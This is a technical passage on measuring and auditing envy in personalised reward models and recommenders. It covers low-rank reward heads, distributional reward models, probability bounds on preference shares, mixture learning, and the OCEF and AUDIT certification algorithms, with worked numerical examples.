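The number of heads need not grow with the number of users if each user envies only a few others. Weller and colleagues point to a construction from 1985, by which a table with at most k pluses in each row has a sign rank of about 2k, however many columns it has. For envy, the model must also place the user's own response correctly, and a short extension shows that 2k + 2 heads are enough. Give each response y_j its own number t_j, and let its head scores be t_j, t_j², and so on up to t_j^(2k+2). A user's weights are then the coefficients of a polynomial. If user i envies the users in a set E, take

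−(t − t_i)² × the product of (t − t_j)² over all j in E.

This polynomial is zero at user i's own response and at the responses i envies, and negative at all the others. A tiny adjustment makes the envied responses score higher than i's own. The constant term cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's, so it needs no head.

Such a model would be useless in practice because some of the gaps it relies on are extremely small. Weller and colleagues note that the original construction requires infinite precision in general, so they ask how many dimensions a model needs if the gaps must have a minimum size. Suppose all head vectors and weight vectors have length 1, so that scores lie between −1 and 1. Suppose also that for every set of k of the n responses, some user scores each response in the set at least 0.2 higher than every response outside it. Two users with different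 sets of favourites then clearly disagree about at least one pair of responses, so their weight vectors must lie some distance apart, and only a limited number of such vectors fit into d dimensions. With 1,000 responses, the model needs at least 23 dimensions for k = 10 and at least 135 for k = 100.

These are minimums, and finding suitable vectors takes more dimensions. Weller and colleagues fitted vectors directly to the correct answers, with no text to interpret and no new cases to predict. They still needed more than 18 dimensions to represent every possible pair of favourites among 100 documents, although the minimum is 4.

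Trained embedding models did much worse than vectors fitted directly to the answers. In one test, 46 short documents list what people like, and each of 1,000 queries about who likes a certain thing has two correct documents. Twelve dimensions are enough for the fitted vectors. The trained models had up to 4,096, yet even the best placed fewer than 60% of the correct documents in the top two. A lack of dimensions can't explain this, so adding heads to a reward model may not be enough either. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model given all the documents and queries together, answered all 1,000 correctly. A reward model that takes a user's profile and the response together as input also avoids the limit on dimensions, but it has to run again for every user.

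### Too few factors in a recommender

Do and colleagues used film and music data to simulate a recommender that has the weighted-heads form. An item's latent factors are its head scores, and a user's factors are the weights. Envy was zero with one factor, rose as factors were added, and fell again once there were many.

They measured this envy using the simulated true preferences rather than the recommender's predictions. Suppose a system has mistakenly learned Ana's weights for Ben, and it gives him S while someone else receives L. The system predicts that Ben rates S at 8 and L at 3, so he appears to envy nobody. He actually rates S at 4 and L at 8, which is an envy gap of 4. A system that always gives each user the response with the highest predicted score from a common set will look envy-free by its own predictions, however few heads it has and however wrong its weights are. An auditor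 therefore shouldn't measure envy with the same reward model that chose the responses.

Envy depends on the recommender's inverse temperature as well as the number of factors. Do and colleagues' recommender picks items at random but favours those with higher predicted scores, and the inverse temperature controls how strongly. With 48 factors, there was no envy on either dataset at an inverse temperature of 5, but there was at 10. This is probably because a system that favours its top predictions more strongly also shows users more of its mistakes.

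### Learning the heads and the weights

Developers can define the heads themselves or learn them from users' choices. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses the second approach. A pre-trained language model turns each response into a long list of features, a shared function reduces the list to d head scores, and each user has d weights. Training fits the function and all users' weights together, using everyone's choices. For a new user, training keeps the function fixed and fits only that user's weights.

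Sharing the heads greatly reduces the number of parameters the model has to learn. Suppose there are 4,096 features, 32 heads and 1,000 users. If the shared function is linear, it has 4,096 × 32 parameters and each user adds 32 more, for a total of about 163,000. Separate linear models on the same features would need 4,096 parameters per user, or about 4.1 million.

Park and colleagues bound how far a policy trained on the learned rewards falls short of a target policy, which can be the user's ideal one. The shortfall is at most proportional to the square root of the sum of two terms. The first comes from errors in the shared heads, and choices by all users help to reduce it. The second is proportional to d/m, where d is the number of heads and m is the number of choices by each user, and only that user's own choices can reduce it. In the worst case, no method can bring the shortfall below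 the order of √(d/m). Twice as many heads therefore require about twice as many choices from each user to keep d/m the same, and halving the shortfall requires four times as many.

The bound assumes that users' weights are spread about evenly in all directions. If hardly any training user cares about a quality such as plain language, their choices provide little information about which responses have it, and the model may not learn a head for it. The weights then can't represent a new user's strong preference for plain language, no matter how many choices that user makes. Park and colleagues also assume that the data determine the heads only up to a rotation or reflection, with the same transformation applied to the weights. This transformation leaves every envy gap unchanged, but it can change which responses dominate others, and a learned head need not correspond to a simple quality such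 as brevity.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, built such a model from Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model, by replacing its single output with d outputs, or heads. Once the heads are fixed, a new user's weights can be fitted by ordinary logistic regression on the differences in head scores, which has no misleading local optima and so works reliably with little data. Barreto and colleagues mention that two other groups, led by Shenfeld and by Bose, proposed the same architecture at about the same time. Such models are also called low-rank, because the table of all users' scores for all responses has a rank of at most d.

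Barreto and colleagues tested how many comparisons a new user must supply by simulating users who like or dislike each of 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs.

| Comparisons from each new user | New users | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 simulated users | about 70% of choices predicted correctly, with 32 heads |
| 30 | 500 simulated users | good adaptation, with only slight gains from more comparisons |
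| 50 | existing reward models, each left out of training in turn | as good as or clearly better than a shared model in most cases |

Ten comparisons are too few to identify a user completely. The 13 likes and dislikes allow 2^13 = 8,192 types of user, while ten choices between two responses have only 2^10 = 1,024 possible outcomes. An accuracy of 70% is also far too low for an envy check that compares each user with many others. The test with 50 comparisons is closer to real preferences because developers had trained the existing reward models on human choices, but each model represents an average over many people.

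The heads have to come from training that distinguishes between users. Barreto and colleagues also took a shared reward model and fitted a new last layer to each user's ten choices. The result was no more accurate than the original shared model, which suggests that training on pooled choices had discarded the features on which users differ. A developer therefore probably can't turn an existing shared model into an envy detector just by adding weights for each user. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two large language models from 2024, did no better than chance when given the same ten choices in their prompt. The simulated tastes may have been unusually hard for them, because some concerned the number of adverbs, which few real people care about.

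Learning the heads and learning the weights require different data. For a fixed number of comparisons, Barreto and colleagues' error bound for predicting new users' choices is lowest when every comparison comes from a different rater, because more choices from the same people can't show what others want. But one choice gives very little information about a user's own weights. For an envy check, a developer could learn the heads from many raters who each make a few choices, then collect about 30 more choices from each user whose envy it wants to measure.

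## Reward models that predict a distribution of scores

Collecting thirty choices from every user takes effort, and many preference datasets don't record who made which choice. Distributional reward models don't need that record. Like a shared reward model, they take only the prompt and the response as inputs, but they output a range of scores instead of a single number. The range should be wide for a response that people disagree about.

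### How the method works

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning after showing that a single score trained on pooled choices follows the Borda count. Their model is trained to predict how all users' ratings of a response y are spread, but not which user gave which rating. These ratings are y's column in the evaluation table with the row labels removed.

These reward models come in two versions. The mean-and-variance version outputs the mean μ(y) and standard deviation s(y) of a normal distribution. The categorical version outputs a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1.

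Both versions learn from ordinary comparisons. In the mean-and-variance version, the Bradley-Terry formula gives way to

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = Φ( (μ(y⁺) − μ(y⁻)) / √(s(y⁺)² + s(y⁻)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the probability that a score drawn from y⁺'s distribution exceeds a score drawn separately from y⁻'s. If the means differ by 2 and both standard deviations are 1, the probability is 0.92. If both are 3, it drops to 0.68. The categorical version adds up the probabilities of all pairs of scores in which y⁺ scores higher, and counts ties as half. The loss has the same form as in Bradley-Terry training.

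Many recorded choices together can reveal the spread of users' scores for a response, even though no choice contains a score. Suppose everyone rates response T at 5 and response W at 2, while half the users rate response R at 10 and the other half rate it at 0. T always beats W, but R wins half its comparisons against T and half against W. No single score for R fits these results, because it would have to equal both T's score and W's. A distributional model can fit them by giving R a wide spread, which brings its predicted chances of beating T and W both close to 50%. Choices determine the spread only relative to the differences between means, since doubling every mean and standard deviation changes no prediction.

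To measure disagreement in a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use

r² = (variance of the means across responses) / (that variance + average variance within a response).

If everyone agreed about every response, r² would be 1. The share of the variation that the prompt and response don't explain is 1 − r². This share need not shrink as the dataset grows, because it is meant to reflect disagreement rather than a lack of data.

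### What the original experiments found

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful response in one part and the less harmful one in the other. The criterion wasn't an input to the model, but it was often predictable from the prompt, because the harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

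| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected more disagreement in the mixed data. But the mean-and-variance version's r² for the mixed data is the same as the categorical version's r² for the harmlessness data alone. So a developer can compare datasets using r² from one version, but can't read r² as the share of people who disagree.

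The distributions also helped identify risky responses. The researchers collected 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A shared reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs. The categorical model did worse when it ranked responses by their mean score (32.1%), but much better when it ranked them by the lowest 1% of their distribution (13.4%). The categorical model's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the shared model.

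An auditor could similarly use the spread to find responses whose recipients are worth asking about envy. The evidence for this use is indirect, because the disagreement in the experiment came from two sets of instructions rather than differences in taste.

### Newer distributional models

A normal distribution has one peak, so it represents opposing camps badly. Ana and Ben rate S at 8 and 4, but a normal distribution with the same mean and spread is highest at 6, which neither of them gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) doesn't assume any shape. Its model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and response, until a score remains. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form several clusters.

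They compared the results with a dataset in which several people had rated each response from 0 to 4. On helpfulness, the ratings differed by at least two points in 43% of cases. The distance between predicted and actual distributions averaged 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same distribution for every response. On correctness, the model did better than this baseline on one measure of distance and worse on two others. It predicted separate clusters for 63% of the responses that had both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of those on which raters differed by at most one point. Predicted clusters are therefore weak evidence that people disagree about a particular response.

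Some models output a distribution that represents the model's uncertainty, not the observed spread among annotators. *Z-Reward* (2026), which covers images generated from text, interprets its predicted probabilities for several score levels this way. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that reads example choices and predicts a distribution for the probability that one response beats another. The model assumes that the examples share one criterion. If they all came from Ana, the spread would show uncertainty about Ana's preferences, not disagreement between her and Ben.

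### Different users behind the same distributions

Suppose a distributional model has learned exactly how ratings of S and L are spread. The ratings of S are half 8s and half 4s, and the ratings of L are half 8s and half 3s. These ratings could come from Ana and Ben, or from two other users, Carla and Dan.

| | Rating of S | Rating of L | Receives | Envy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 3 | S | −5 |
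| Ben | 4 | 8 | L | −4 |
| Carla | 8 | 8 | S | 0 |
| Dan | 4 | 3 | L | 1 |

In each pair, the first user receives S and the second receives L. Ana and Ben don't envy each other, but Dan envies Carla. The distributions are the same for both pairs, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the two cases. The model keeps the spread of ratings for each response but not whether the person who rates S high also rates L low.

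*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) calls such distributions "column-wise" and distributions over whole reward functions "row-wise". It focuses mainly on tasks that take many steps, such as controlling a robot, where it matters whether the same group loses out at every step. It treats separate distributions as adequate for chatbots, since the risk of a bad answer depends only on that answer's own scores. But envy depends on a comparison between two responses, so detecting it requires the link between their scores even when there is only one prompt.

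Training on choices can also distort the predicted distributions. Ana and Ben choose S half the time between them. Carla and Dan choose it 75% of the time if Carla picks at random. But the correct distributions, with separate draws for S and L, give S a 62.5% chance of being chosen in both cases, so the model has to move away from them to fit the recorded choices. This error would remain with more data because it comes from treating one person's two ratings as unrelated. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open under what conditions their method recovers the true distributions.

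### How much separate distributions leave open

Separate distributions limit how many users can prefer one response to another. Suppose 70% of users rate S above 5 and 60% rate L above 5. At most 60% can rate both above 5, and at least 70 + 60 − 100 = 30% must. These limits are the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds. So between 10% and 40% of users rate S above 5 and L at 5 or below, which means at least 10% prefer S.

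Any rating t can serve as the dividing line instead of 5. The Makarov bounds use the lines that give the tightest limits. Write F_S(t) and F_L(t) for the shares of users who rate S and L at t or below. If there are no ties, then

max over t of [F_S(t) − F_L(t)] ≤ share preferring L ≤ 1 − max over t of [F_L(t) − F_S(t)].

Both bounds are standard results in probability theory, but nobody seems to have applied them to envy. Suppose a large population's ratings are normally distributed with the example's means and standard deviations, which are a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 for S, and 5.5 and 2.5 for L.

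- The first difference is largest at t ≈ 9.4, where F_S is 95.44% and F_L is 93.96%. At least 1.5% of users therefore prefer L.
- The second difference is largest at t ≈ 4.4, where F_L is 33.0% and F_S is 21.2%. At most 100 − 11.8 = 88.2% of users therefore prefer L.

The formula used in training gives a single answer, 44%, only because it assumes that a user's ratings of S and L are independent. An auditor who instead assumes that the two ratings are jointly normal with an unknown correlation can narrow the range to 16–46%. Joint normality would be hard to justify if users fall into opposing camps.

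### Why a win rate is not enough

A developer could avoid these bounds by directly measuring the share of users who prefer L to S, called the population win rate of L over S. But envy also depends on who received which response. If half the users prefer each response, the win rate is 50% whether everyone receives their favourite and no one is envious, or everyone receives the other response and everyone is envious.

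Let p be the share of users who prefer L and q the share who received it, and suppose nobody is indifferent. By the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, the share of users who envy someone is at least |p − q| and at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. With p = q = 0.5, the range is 0% to 100%. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.2, at least half of users are envious, because too few people received L. A win rate can therefore prove that there is envy, but it can rule envy out only if everyone prefers the same response and receives it.

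Even this lower limit holds only if the choices reflect real preferences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes lasting differences between people from indifference that a forced choice hides. If all users were indifferent between S and L and chose at random, the win rate would be about 50%, and nobody would envy anyone under any allocation. Letting annotators report ties can reveal such cases.

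### Distributions over whole reward functions

A model that learns a distribution over whole reward functions preserves the link between a person's scores for different responses. The simplest form is a mixture, which consists of a few reward functions and the share of users that each one describes. Each function scores every response, so it gives a complete row of the evaluation table for one kind of user.

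Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learn such a mixture with a procedure called expectation-maximisation:

1. Start with a chosen number of reward functions.
2. Assign each annotator to the function that makes their recorded choices most probable.
3. Retrain each function on the choices of the annotators assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result settles.

The researchers tested this on 60 users simulated by GPT-4, 30 from each of two groups with different preferences. After four rounds, every user was in the right group. The test was easy, since they had set the number of groups to two in advance. Still, the alternative, a single reward model, did badly when one group was small. With ten majority users for every minority user, it predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices and 42.0% of the minority's.

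Chakraborty and colleagues then train one policy to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. In their test with the ten-to-one ratio, GPT-4 judged this policy better than the starting model by the minority's standard in 60% of cases, compared with 45% for a policy trained on the single reward model. Everyone gets the same policy, so no user can envy another's. The mixture is the part of this method that is useful for a personalised system.

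To estimate envy, an operator needs the mixture and a record of how many users of each kind received each response. For example, 1,000 users might ask the same question, 600 with Ana's tastes and 400 with Ben's.

| Kind of user | Received S | Received L |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers S | 540 | 60 |
| Prefers L | 100 | 300 |

The envious users are the 60 who prefer S but received L and the 100 who prefer L but received S, or 16% of the total. Each of the 60 envies the 640 users who received S, and each of the 100 envies the 360 who received L, so there are 60 × 640 + 100 × 360 = 74,400 ordered pairs with envy, about 7.4% of all pairs. From the win rate and the number of copies of each response, an auditor could conclude only that between 4% and 76% of users are envious. With the table, the auditor can narrow this to 16% but can't identify which users are envious.

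#### Errors in assigning users

Such an estimate can tolerate some mistakes about individuals. Suppose the operator assigns 10% of users to the wrong kind, regardless of what they received. The table will then show 0.9 × 16% + 0.1 × 84% = 22.8% of users as envious. If the auditor knows the error rate, they can calculate the true figure as (22.8% − 10%) / 0.8 = 16%, even though nobody knows which users the operator assigned wrongly.

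The correction fails if the system uses the same assignments to choose its answers, just as a recommender looks envy-free when judged by its own predictions. If every user received the answer that their assigned kind likes best, the table would show no envy, although 10% of users would be envious. The auditor therefore needs to assign users to kinds based on choices that the system did not use.

#### Learning the mixture from anonymous choices

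Expectation-maximisation needs several choices from each annotator and data showing which choices came from the same person. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that large datasets are often anonymous or contain too few comparisons per person.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a set of weighted reward functions without using annotators' identities in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. For any two responses, the total weight of the functions that prefer one response should match the share of annotators who prefer it. If 60% of annotators prefer a response, a single function that also prefers it puts 100% of the weight on it, an error of 40 percentage points. Each new function is trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, two to four functions together matched the shares better than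 any single function could.

However, Halpern and colleagues point out that infinitely many mixtures can produce the same shares. An example adapted from an appendix by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how this affects envy. The example compares two populations, and M is again a medium-length answer.

| | Half the users rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| First population | S, M, L | L, M, S |
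| Second population | M, S, L | L, S, M |

In both populations, each response beats each of the others 50% of the time. Suppose the system assigns the three responses at random. In the first population, every user who received M envies the people with S or the people with L, but not both. In the second, half of the users who received M envy nobody, and the other half envy everyone with S or L. The share of pairs with envy is the same, so a mixture that matches the pairwise shares is enough to test Balcan and Noothigattu's condition, as long as tastes are unrelated to what people received. But all of M's recipients envy someone in the first population, and only half do in the second. The same mixture could therefore give the wrong answer in a check that counts envious users, as Do and colleagues' does.

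Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also work without knowing who made each choice. They go through the recorded choices one at a time in random order, discarding candidate reward functions that disagree with the current choice unless that would discard all that remain. Different orders favour different groups, so repeating the process with small random changes to the functions produces a varied set. In a simulation with two groups, the set contained a suitable function for each. But the method is designed to cover every group, not to represent each in proportion to its size, so an auditor would have to measure the groups' sizes separately.

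*The Sign Estimator* (2025) estimates only the population's average utility, on the grounds that the mixture is often impossible to identify. This again gives everyone a single row. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports the more useful result that pairwise choices from annotators of unknown types can't identify the distribution of preferences, and that rankings of at least three responses are needed. In the example, asking each person to rank S, M and L would distinguish the populations, because nobody in the first population ranks M highest and half of the second do.

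## Checking for envy by asking users, and how many judgements it takes

An auditor with a user-conditioned reward model can fill in the whole evaluation table without asking users any more questions. But the table shows real envy only if the model's predictions are right, and operators often use the same predictions to choose the responses.

### Passing one's own model's check

*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the aim of personalisation as finding, for each user, the policy that scores highest on a reward function for that user. Write û_i(π) for the value that the learned reward model gives policy π on user i's prompts. If π_i has the highest possible value for i, then

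û_i(π_i) ≥ û_i(π_j) for every user j,

because π_j is one of the alternatives to π_i. This is Do and colleagues' proof that optimal policies are envy-free, with predicted evaluations in place of real ones, so the check finds no envy however wrong the predictions are. An operator could replace all the scores with random numbers, give each user the response with the highest number, and still pass.

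Do and colleagues object that earlier algorithms for fair recommendation rely on estimated preferences, so they can't guarantee fairness to users without separate evidence that the estimates match what users want. A second reward model, trained on different choices, would catch some of the first model's errors. But both models could be wrong about the same people, such as users with rare tastes, so the evidence has to come from users.

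### Envy caused by the training penalty

The proof assumes that each policy maximises predicted reward and nothing else. With the usual penalty for moving away from a shared reference policy π_0, the policy for user i instead maximises

û_i(π) − β KL(π‖π_0).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π‖π_0) is the average of log[π(y | x)/π_0(y | x)] over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the policies are the same and grows as they differ more. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, as τ does in the earlier formula for P-RLHF.

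No published source seems to work out what this means for envy, but the derivation is short. Suppose all users ask the same question, and write KL_i for the divergence of π_i from π_0. Since π_i is the best policy for i after the penalty,

û_i(π_i) − β KL_i ≥ û_i(π_j) − β KL_j,

and therefore

û_i(π_j) − û_i(π_i) ≤ β (KL_j − KL_i).

So user i can appear to envy user j only if j's policy is further from the reference. The exact gap is smaller than this limit. The optimal policy π_i(y | x) is proportional to π_0(y | x) · exp(r(x, y, i)/β), and substituting this gives

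û_i(π_j) − û_i(π_i) = β [KL_j − KL_i − KL(π_j‖π_i)].

The last divergence is positive unless the two policies are identical.

Suppose Ben and a new user, Eva, both prefer L to S, the reference policy gives each answer half the time, and β = 1. The reward model has learned to score L above S by 4 points for Ben but only 1 point for Eva. Ben then receives L with probability σ(4) ≈ 0.98, and Eva with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. By the scores the model learned for her, Eva envies Ben by about 0.25 points, compared with a limit of 0.49.

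Eva's scores may cover a small range because her choices are inconsistent, or because the model has little data about her and keeps her scores close to the average user's. If she likes L as much as Ben does, her real gap is about 1 point, four times the gap in the model's scores. New users could therefore envy established users with the same tastes. Rescaling each user's scores to a similar range, as Poddar and colleagues do for another reason, would remove this kind of envy.

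However, the penalty doesn't make the check reliable. By the reward model's scores, a user can envy only someone whose policy is further from the reference than their own, so the check can never find two users envying each other. If the reward model had confused Ana's tastes with Ben's, each would receive the other's favourite answer most of the time, and the check would miss the envy of at least one of them.

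### Showing users each other's answers

Do and colleagues test for envy by letting users judge policy swaps. At each step, the auditor shows the user either their normal recommendation or one from another user's policy. The user's reaction counts as a number between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a click. Their algorithm, OCEF (online certification of envy-freeness), tests one user against K other policies:

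1. Pick one of the policies still under test.
2. Show its recommendation, unless this could harm the user's experience too much or the estimate for the user's own policy is less precise than the others. In either case, show the user's own recommendation.
3. Record the reaction and update the estimates.
4. Stop if the user clearly prefers another policy. Otherwise, drop any policy that clearly isn't better by more than the tolerance ε, and stop when none is left.

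Let μ_0 be the user's true average evaluation of their own policy and μ_k that of the k-th other policy. After N_k reactions to policy k, the auditor has an observed average m_k and a margin of error c_k. One version of the formula for the margin is

c_k = √[(4/N_k) · ln((2(K + 1)/θ) · ln(2N_k))], where θ = ln 2 · √(δ/6).

The probability that any of the true averages ever falls outside its interval m_k ± c_k is at most δ/2. An ordinary confidence interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. If an auditor checked such an interval after every reaction and stopped when the result seemed clear, false findings would be much more common. The extra logarithm widens the intervals enough that the δ/2 bound holds even with repeated checking.

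The auditor reports envy when

m_k − c_k > m_0 + c_0 for some k,

and drops policy k when

m_k + c_k ≤ m_0 − c_0 + ε.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and a user's own policy has an average of 0.60 ± 0.02. A policy at 0.55 ± 0.03 drops out because its upper limit, 0.58, is below 0.63, the lower limit of the user's own policy plus ε. A policy at 0.66 ± 0.03 proves envy because its lower limit, 0.63, is above 0.62, the upper limit of the user's own policy. A policy at 0.62 ± 0.03 meets neither condition, so more reactions are needed.

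Only the rule for concluding that there is no envy uses the tolerance ε. If both rules used it, the audit might never end when a policy was better by exactly ε. Under Do and colleagues' rules, either verdict is correct when the true gap is between 0 and ε, so the auditor never has to resolve a difference smaller than ε/2.

#### The limit on harm

Testing other policies means sometimes giving the user worse recommendations. Do and colleagues therefore require that, at every step t,

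(1/t) · (μ_{k_1} + … + μ_{k_t}) ≥ (1 − ρ) μ_0,

where k_s is the policy shown at step s and ρ is the share of normal quality that the user may lose. If a user's own policy is worth 0.6, the others are worth 0.3 and ρ is 5%, at most one recommendation in ten can come from another policy. The auditor doesn't know these values, so the algorithm uses pessimistic estimates and tests another policy only when even those satisfy the limit.

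With probability at least 1 − δ, OCEF respects this limit throughout and gives a correct verdict. Its length depends on how hard each policy is to judge, which Do and colleagues measure by

g_k = max(μ_k − μ_0, μ_0 + ε − μ_k).

Ignoring logarithms, the number of steps is of the order of the sum of 1/g_k² over the other policies when the harm limit is loose, and the sum of 1/(ρ μ_0 g_k) when it is strict. Under a strict limit, halving the permitted loss therefore roughly doubles the number of steps. The user's total loss is at most of the order of the sum of 1/g_k. This total stays limited because a very bad policy causes the user more loss each time it is shown but is dropped after fewer showings.

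In small simulations with nine other policies, a moderately strict harm limit often shortened the audit. The limit forces extra showings of the user's own policy, which help settle every comparison because each one uses the estimate for that policy. An even stricter limit made the audit longer.

### From one user to the whole service

An exact audit runs OCEF for every user against everyone else's policy. Do and colleagues' second algorithm, AUDIT, tests their relaxed condition, which lets a share λ of users each envy more than a share γ of the others. It needs a random sample of

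M = ⌈ln(3/δ)/λ⌉ users and K = ⌈ln(3M/δ)/ln(1/(1 − γ))⌉ other policies for each of them.

With δ = 0.05 and λ = γ = 0.1, M is 41 users and K is 75 policies per user, which makes 3,075 comparisons whether the service has 1,000 users or 100 million. If more than 10% of users were too envious, the chance that a random sample of 41 would include none of them is at most 0.9⁴¹ ≈ 1.3%. If a sampled user envied more than 10% of the others, the chance that 75 random policies would include none of the envied ones is at most 0.9⁷⁵ ≈ 0.04%. Reducing both λ and γ to 0.01 raises M to 410 and K to 1,006, which makes 412,460 comparisons.

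AUDIT stops at the first proven case of envy, however small the gap, so a system can fail the audit and still meet the relaxed condition. This makes the audit better than the condition at finding favoured groups. In the earlier example, 95% of users envy a favoured 5%, which the condition allows. But 75 random policies include at least one from the favoured group about 98% of the time, so the audit would almost certainly find this envy. If the favoured group were one user in 10,000, the 3,075 comparisons would include one of its members only about a quarter of the time.

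Do and colleagues ran the audit on their simulated MovieLens and Last.fm users, with 41 users and 75 policies each. Each reaction was 0 or 1, and the simulated preference set the probability of a 1. On each dataset, they audited the two 48-factor recommenders described earlier, one envy-free and one with envy. (The appendix gives the second an inverse temperature of 15 instead of 10.)

In the envy-free systems, the audit made recommendations slightly worse, and the loss grew as the researchers relaxed the harm limit. In the systems with envy, the audit improved recommendations for the envious users, because they saw the output of policies they preferred, and relaxing the limit increased this gain. The results are good evidence that the algorithm works as intended when its assumptions hold. They are weaker evidence about real audits, because the simulated users never got tired and neither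 their tastes nor the policies changed.

### How many judgements one comparison takes

A click takes a second, but comparing two long answers takes much longer, so the number of judgements matters more for a chatbot. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple estimate. Suppose Ana repeatedly chooses between two answers to one of her own prompts, one from her policy and one from Ben's. To estimate the share of choices that go to Ben's policy to within ε with probability 1 − δ, an auditor needs

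n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

independent choices. With ε = δ = 0.05, n is 738. If Ana instead rated both answers from 0 to 1, the differences could range from −1 to 1, and n would be four times as large. Ratings do have an advantage, because a share of choices counts slight and strong preferences equally.

An error rate of 5% per comparison would produce many errors in 3,075 comparisons. Dividing δ by 3,075 keeps the chance of any error at 5% and raises n to 2,344. OCEF's margins are even wider because they also allow for repeated checking.

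| Method | Case | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, direct choices | one comparison | 738 |
| Hoeffding, direct choices | one of 3,075 comparisons | 2,344 |
| OCEF | other policy exactly as good | about 81,000 of each policy |
| OCEF | other policy worse by 0.5 | about 640 of each policy |

The OCEF figures come from the formula for the margin, using the audit's settings and with both policies shown equally often. Adaptive sampling saves effort because it drops clearly worse policies more than 100 times sooner than equally good ones. Each judgement of the user's own policy also counts towards all 75 comparisons.

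Even the most optimistic figure, 738 choices per comparison, is too many to ask of a chatbot's users. Each user would make 55,350 choices, which would take about 920 hours at one minute per choice. At £12 an hour, the audit would cost about £11,000 per user, or £450,000 for all 41.

#### Ways to ask for less

Similar users can share the burden of giving judgements. Do and colleagues define envy between groups by averaging the evaluations of each group's members. They prove that if members of each group differ by at most ε′ in both their tastes and their policies, a system with no envy above ε between groups has none above ε + 4ε′ between individuals. With ε = 0.05 and ε′ = 0.01, the bound for individuals is 0.09. But applying this result requires knowing that the users in a group are similar, and an operator who infers this from the reward model is again relying on its predictions.

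An auditor can also sample pairs of users instead of comparing each user with 75 others. A lemma by Balcan and colleagues implies that with 600 random pairs, the auditor can be 95% confident that the share of pairs with envy in the whole population is at most five percentage points above the share in the sample. Each judge then compares only two policies. At 738 choices per pair, this takes about 12 hours per judge instead of 920, and about 440,000 choices in total instead of 2.3 million, before any allowance for mistakes about individual pairs. This method tests Balcan and colleagues' condition, which concerns only the share of pairs with envy, so it doesn't show whether a few users have most of the envy.

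The reward model could still help by predicting which policies a user is most likely to envy, so that the auditor can test those first. OCEF's guarantee of correctness doesn't depend on which remaining policy the auditor tests next. The auditor would therefore find real envy sooner if the predictions were good, and bad predictions would slow the audit without causing a false verdict. To certify no envy, the auditor would still have to ask about every policy in the sample. No published source seems to have tried combining OCEF with a reward model in this way.

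### Real and simulated judges

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing experiment to an envy audit of language models. They used Li and colleagues' method to train personalised models on the choices of participants in the PRISM study, and invited 530 of these people back two years later. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which: one personalised to them, one trained on everyone's pooled choices, an untuned Llama 3.1 8B, and a Llama model given a description of the user. The experiment took 52 minutes on average, and participants earned £12 an hour.

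Participants rated their own personalised model 5.78 points out of 100 above the untuned one, but only 1.46 points above the one trained on pooled choices. If the gap between a user's own policy and another user's were also about 1.5 points on average, or 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, it would be well below a tolerance of 0.05. Measuring a gap that small by direct choice would take about 8,700 choices per comparison. But large differences in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so this result doesn't rule out strong envy among some users.

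Adding a model personalised to a different participant would make the experiment an envy check. With 530 people and four conversation topics each, the researchers would get 2,120 choices between a participant's own model and someone else's. If the choices were independent, this would be enough to estimate to within about three percentage points how often participants prefer someone else's model. Four choices per person would be too few to show which people were envious.

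Kirk and colleagues also measured how consistently people judge. They ranked the four models by each participant's ratings and compared this ranking with the one the participant gave directly for the same conversations. The favourite model was the same in 68.8% of cases, so a single judgement is weak evidence of what a user prefers.

Simulated judges would be far cheaper, but they did much worse. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, each participant's profile and the transcripts of their conversations. It picked the participant's favourite in 40.1% of cases, where guessing would give 25%. When it held the conversations itself, it was right 32.3% of the time. Yet the four models' overall popularity scores from its judgements had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with those from people's judgements. Newer models may simulate individuals better, but this result shows that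 a simulator can reproduce a population's overall preferences while often mispredicting the individual preferences that an envy check depends on.

### Applying the result to new users

Testing a sample of users is enough to check for envy when a system's rules already cover everyone. Balcan and colleagues study a harder problem, where a developer makes the system envy-free for a sample and then has to decide what everyone else receives. One natural rule gives each new user whatever the most similar person in the sample gets. This works if almost everyone closely resembles someone in the sample, but the required sample size grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a user.

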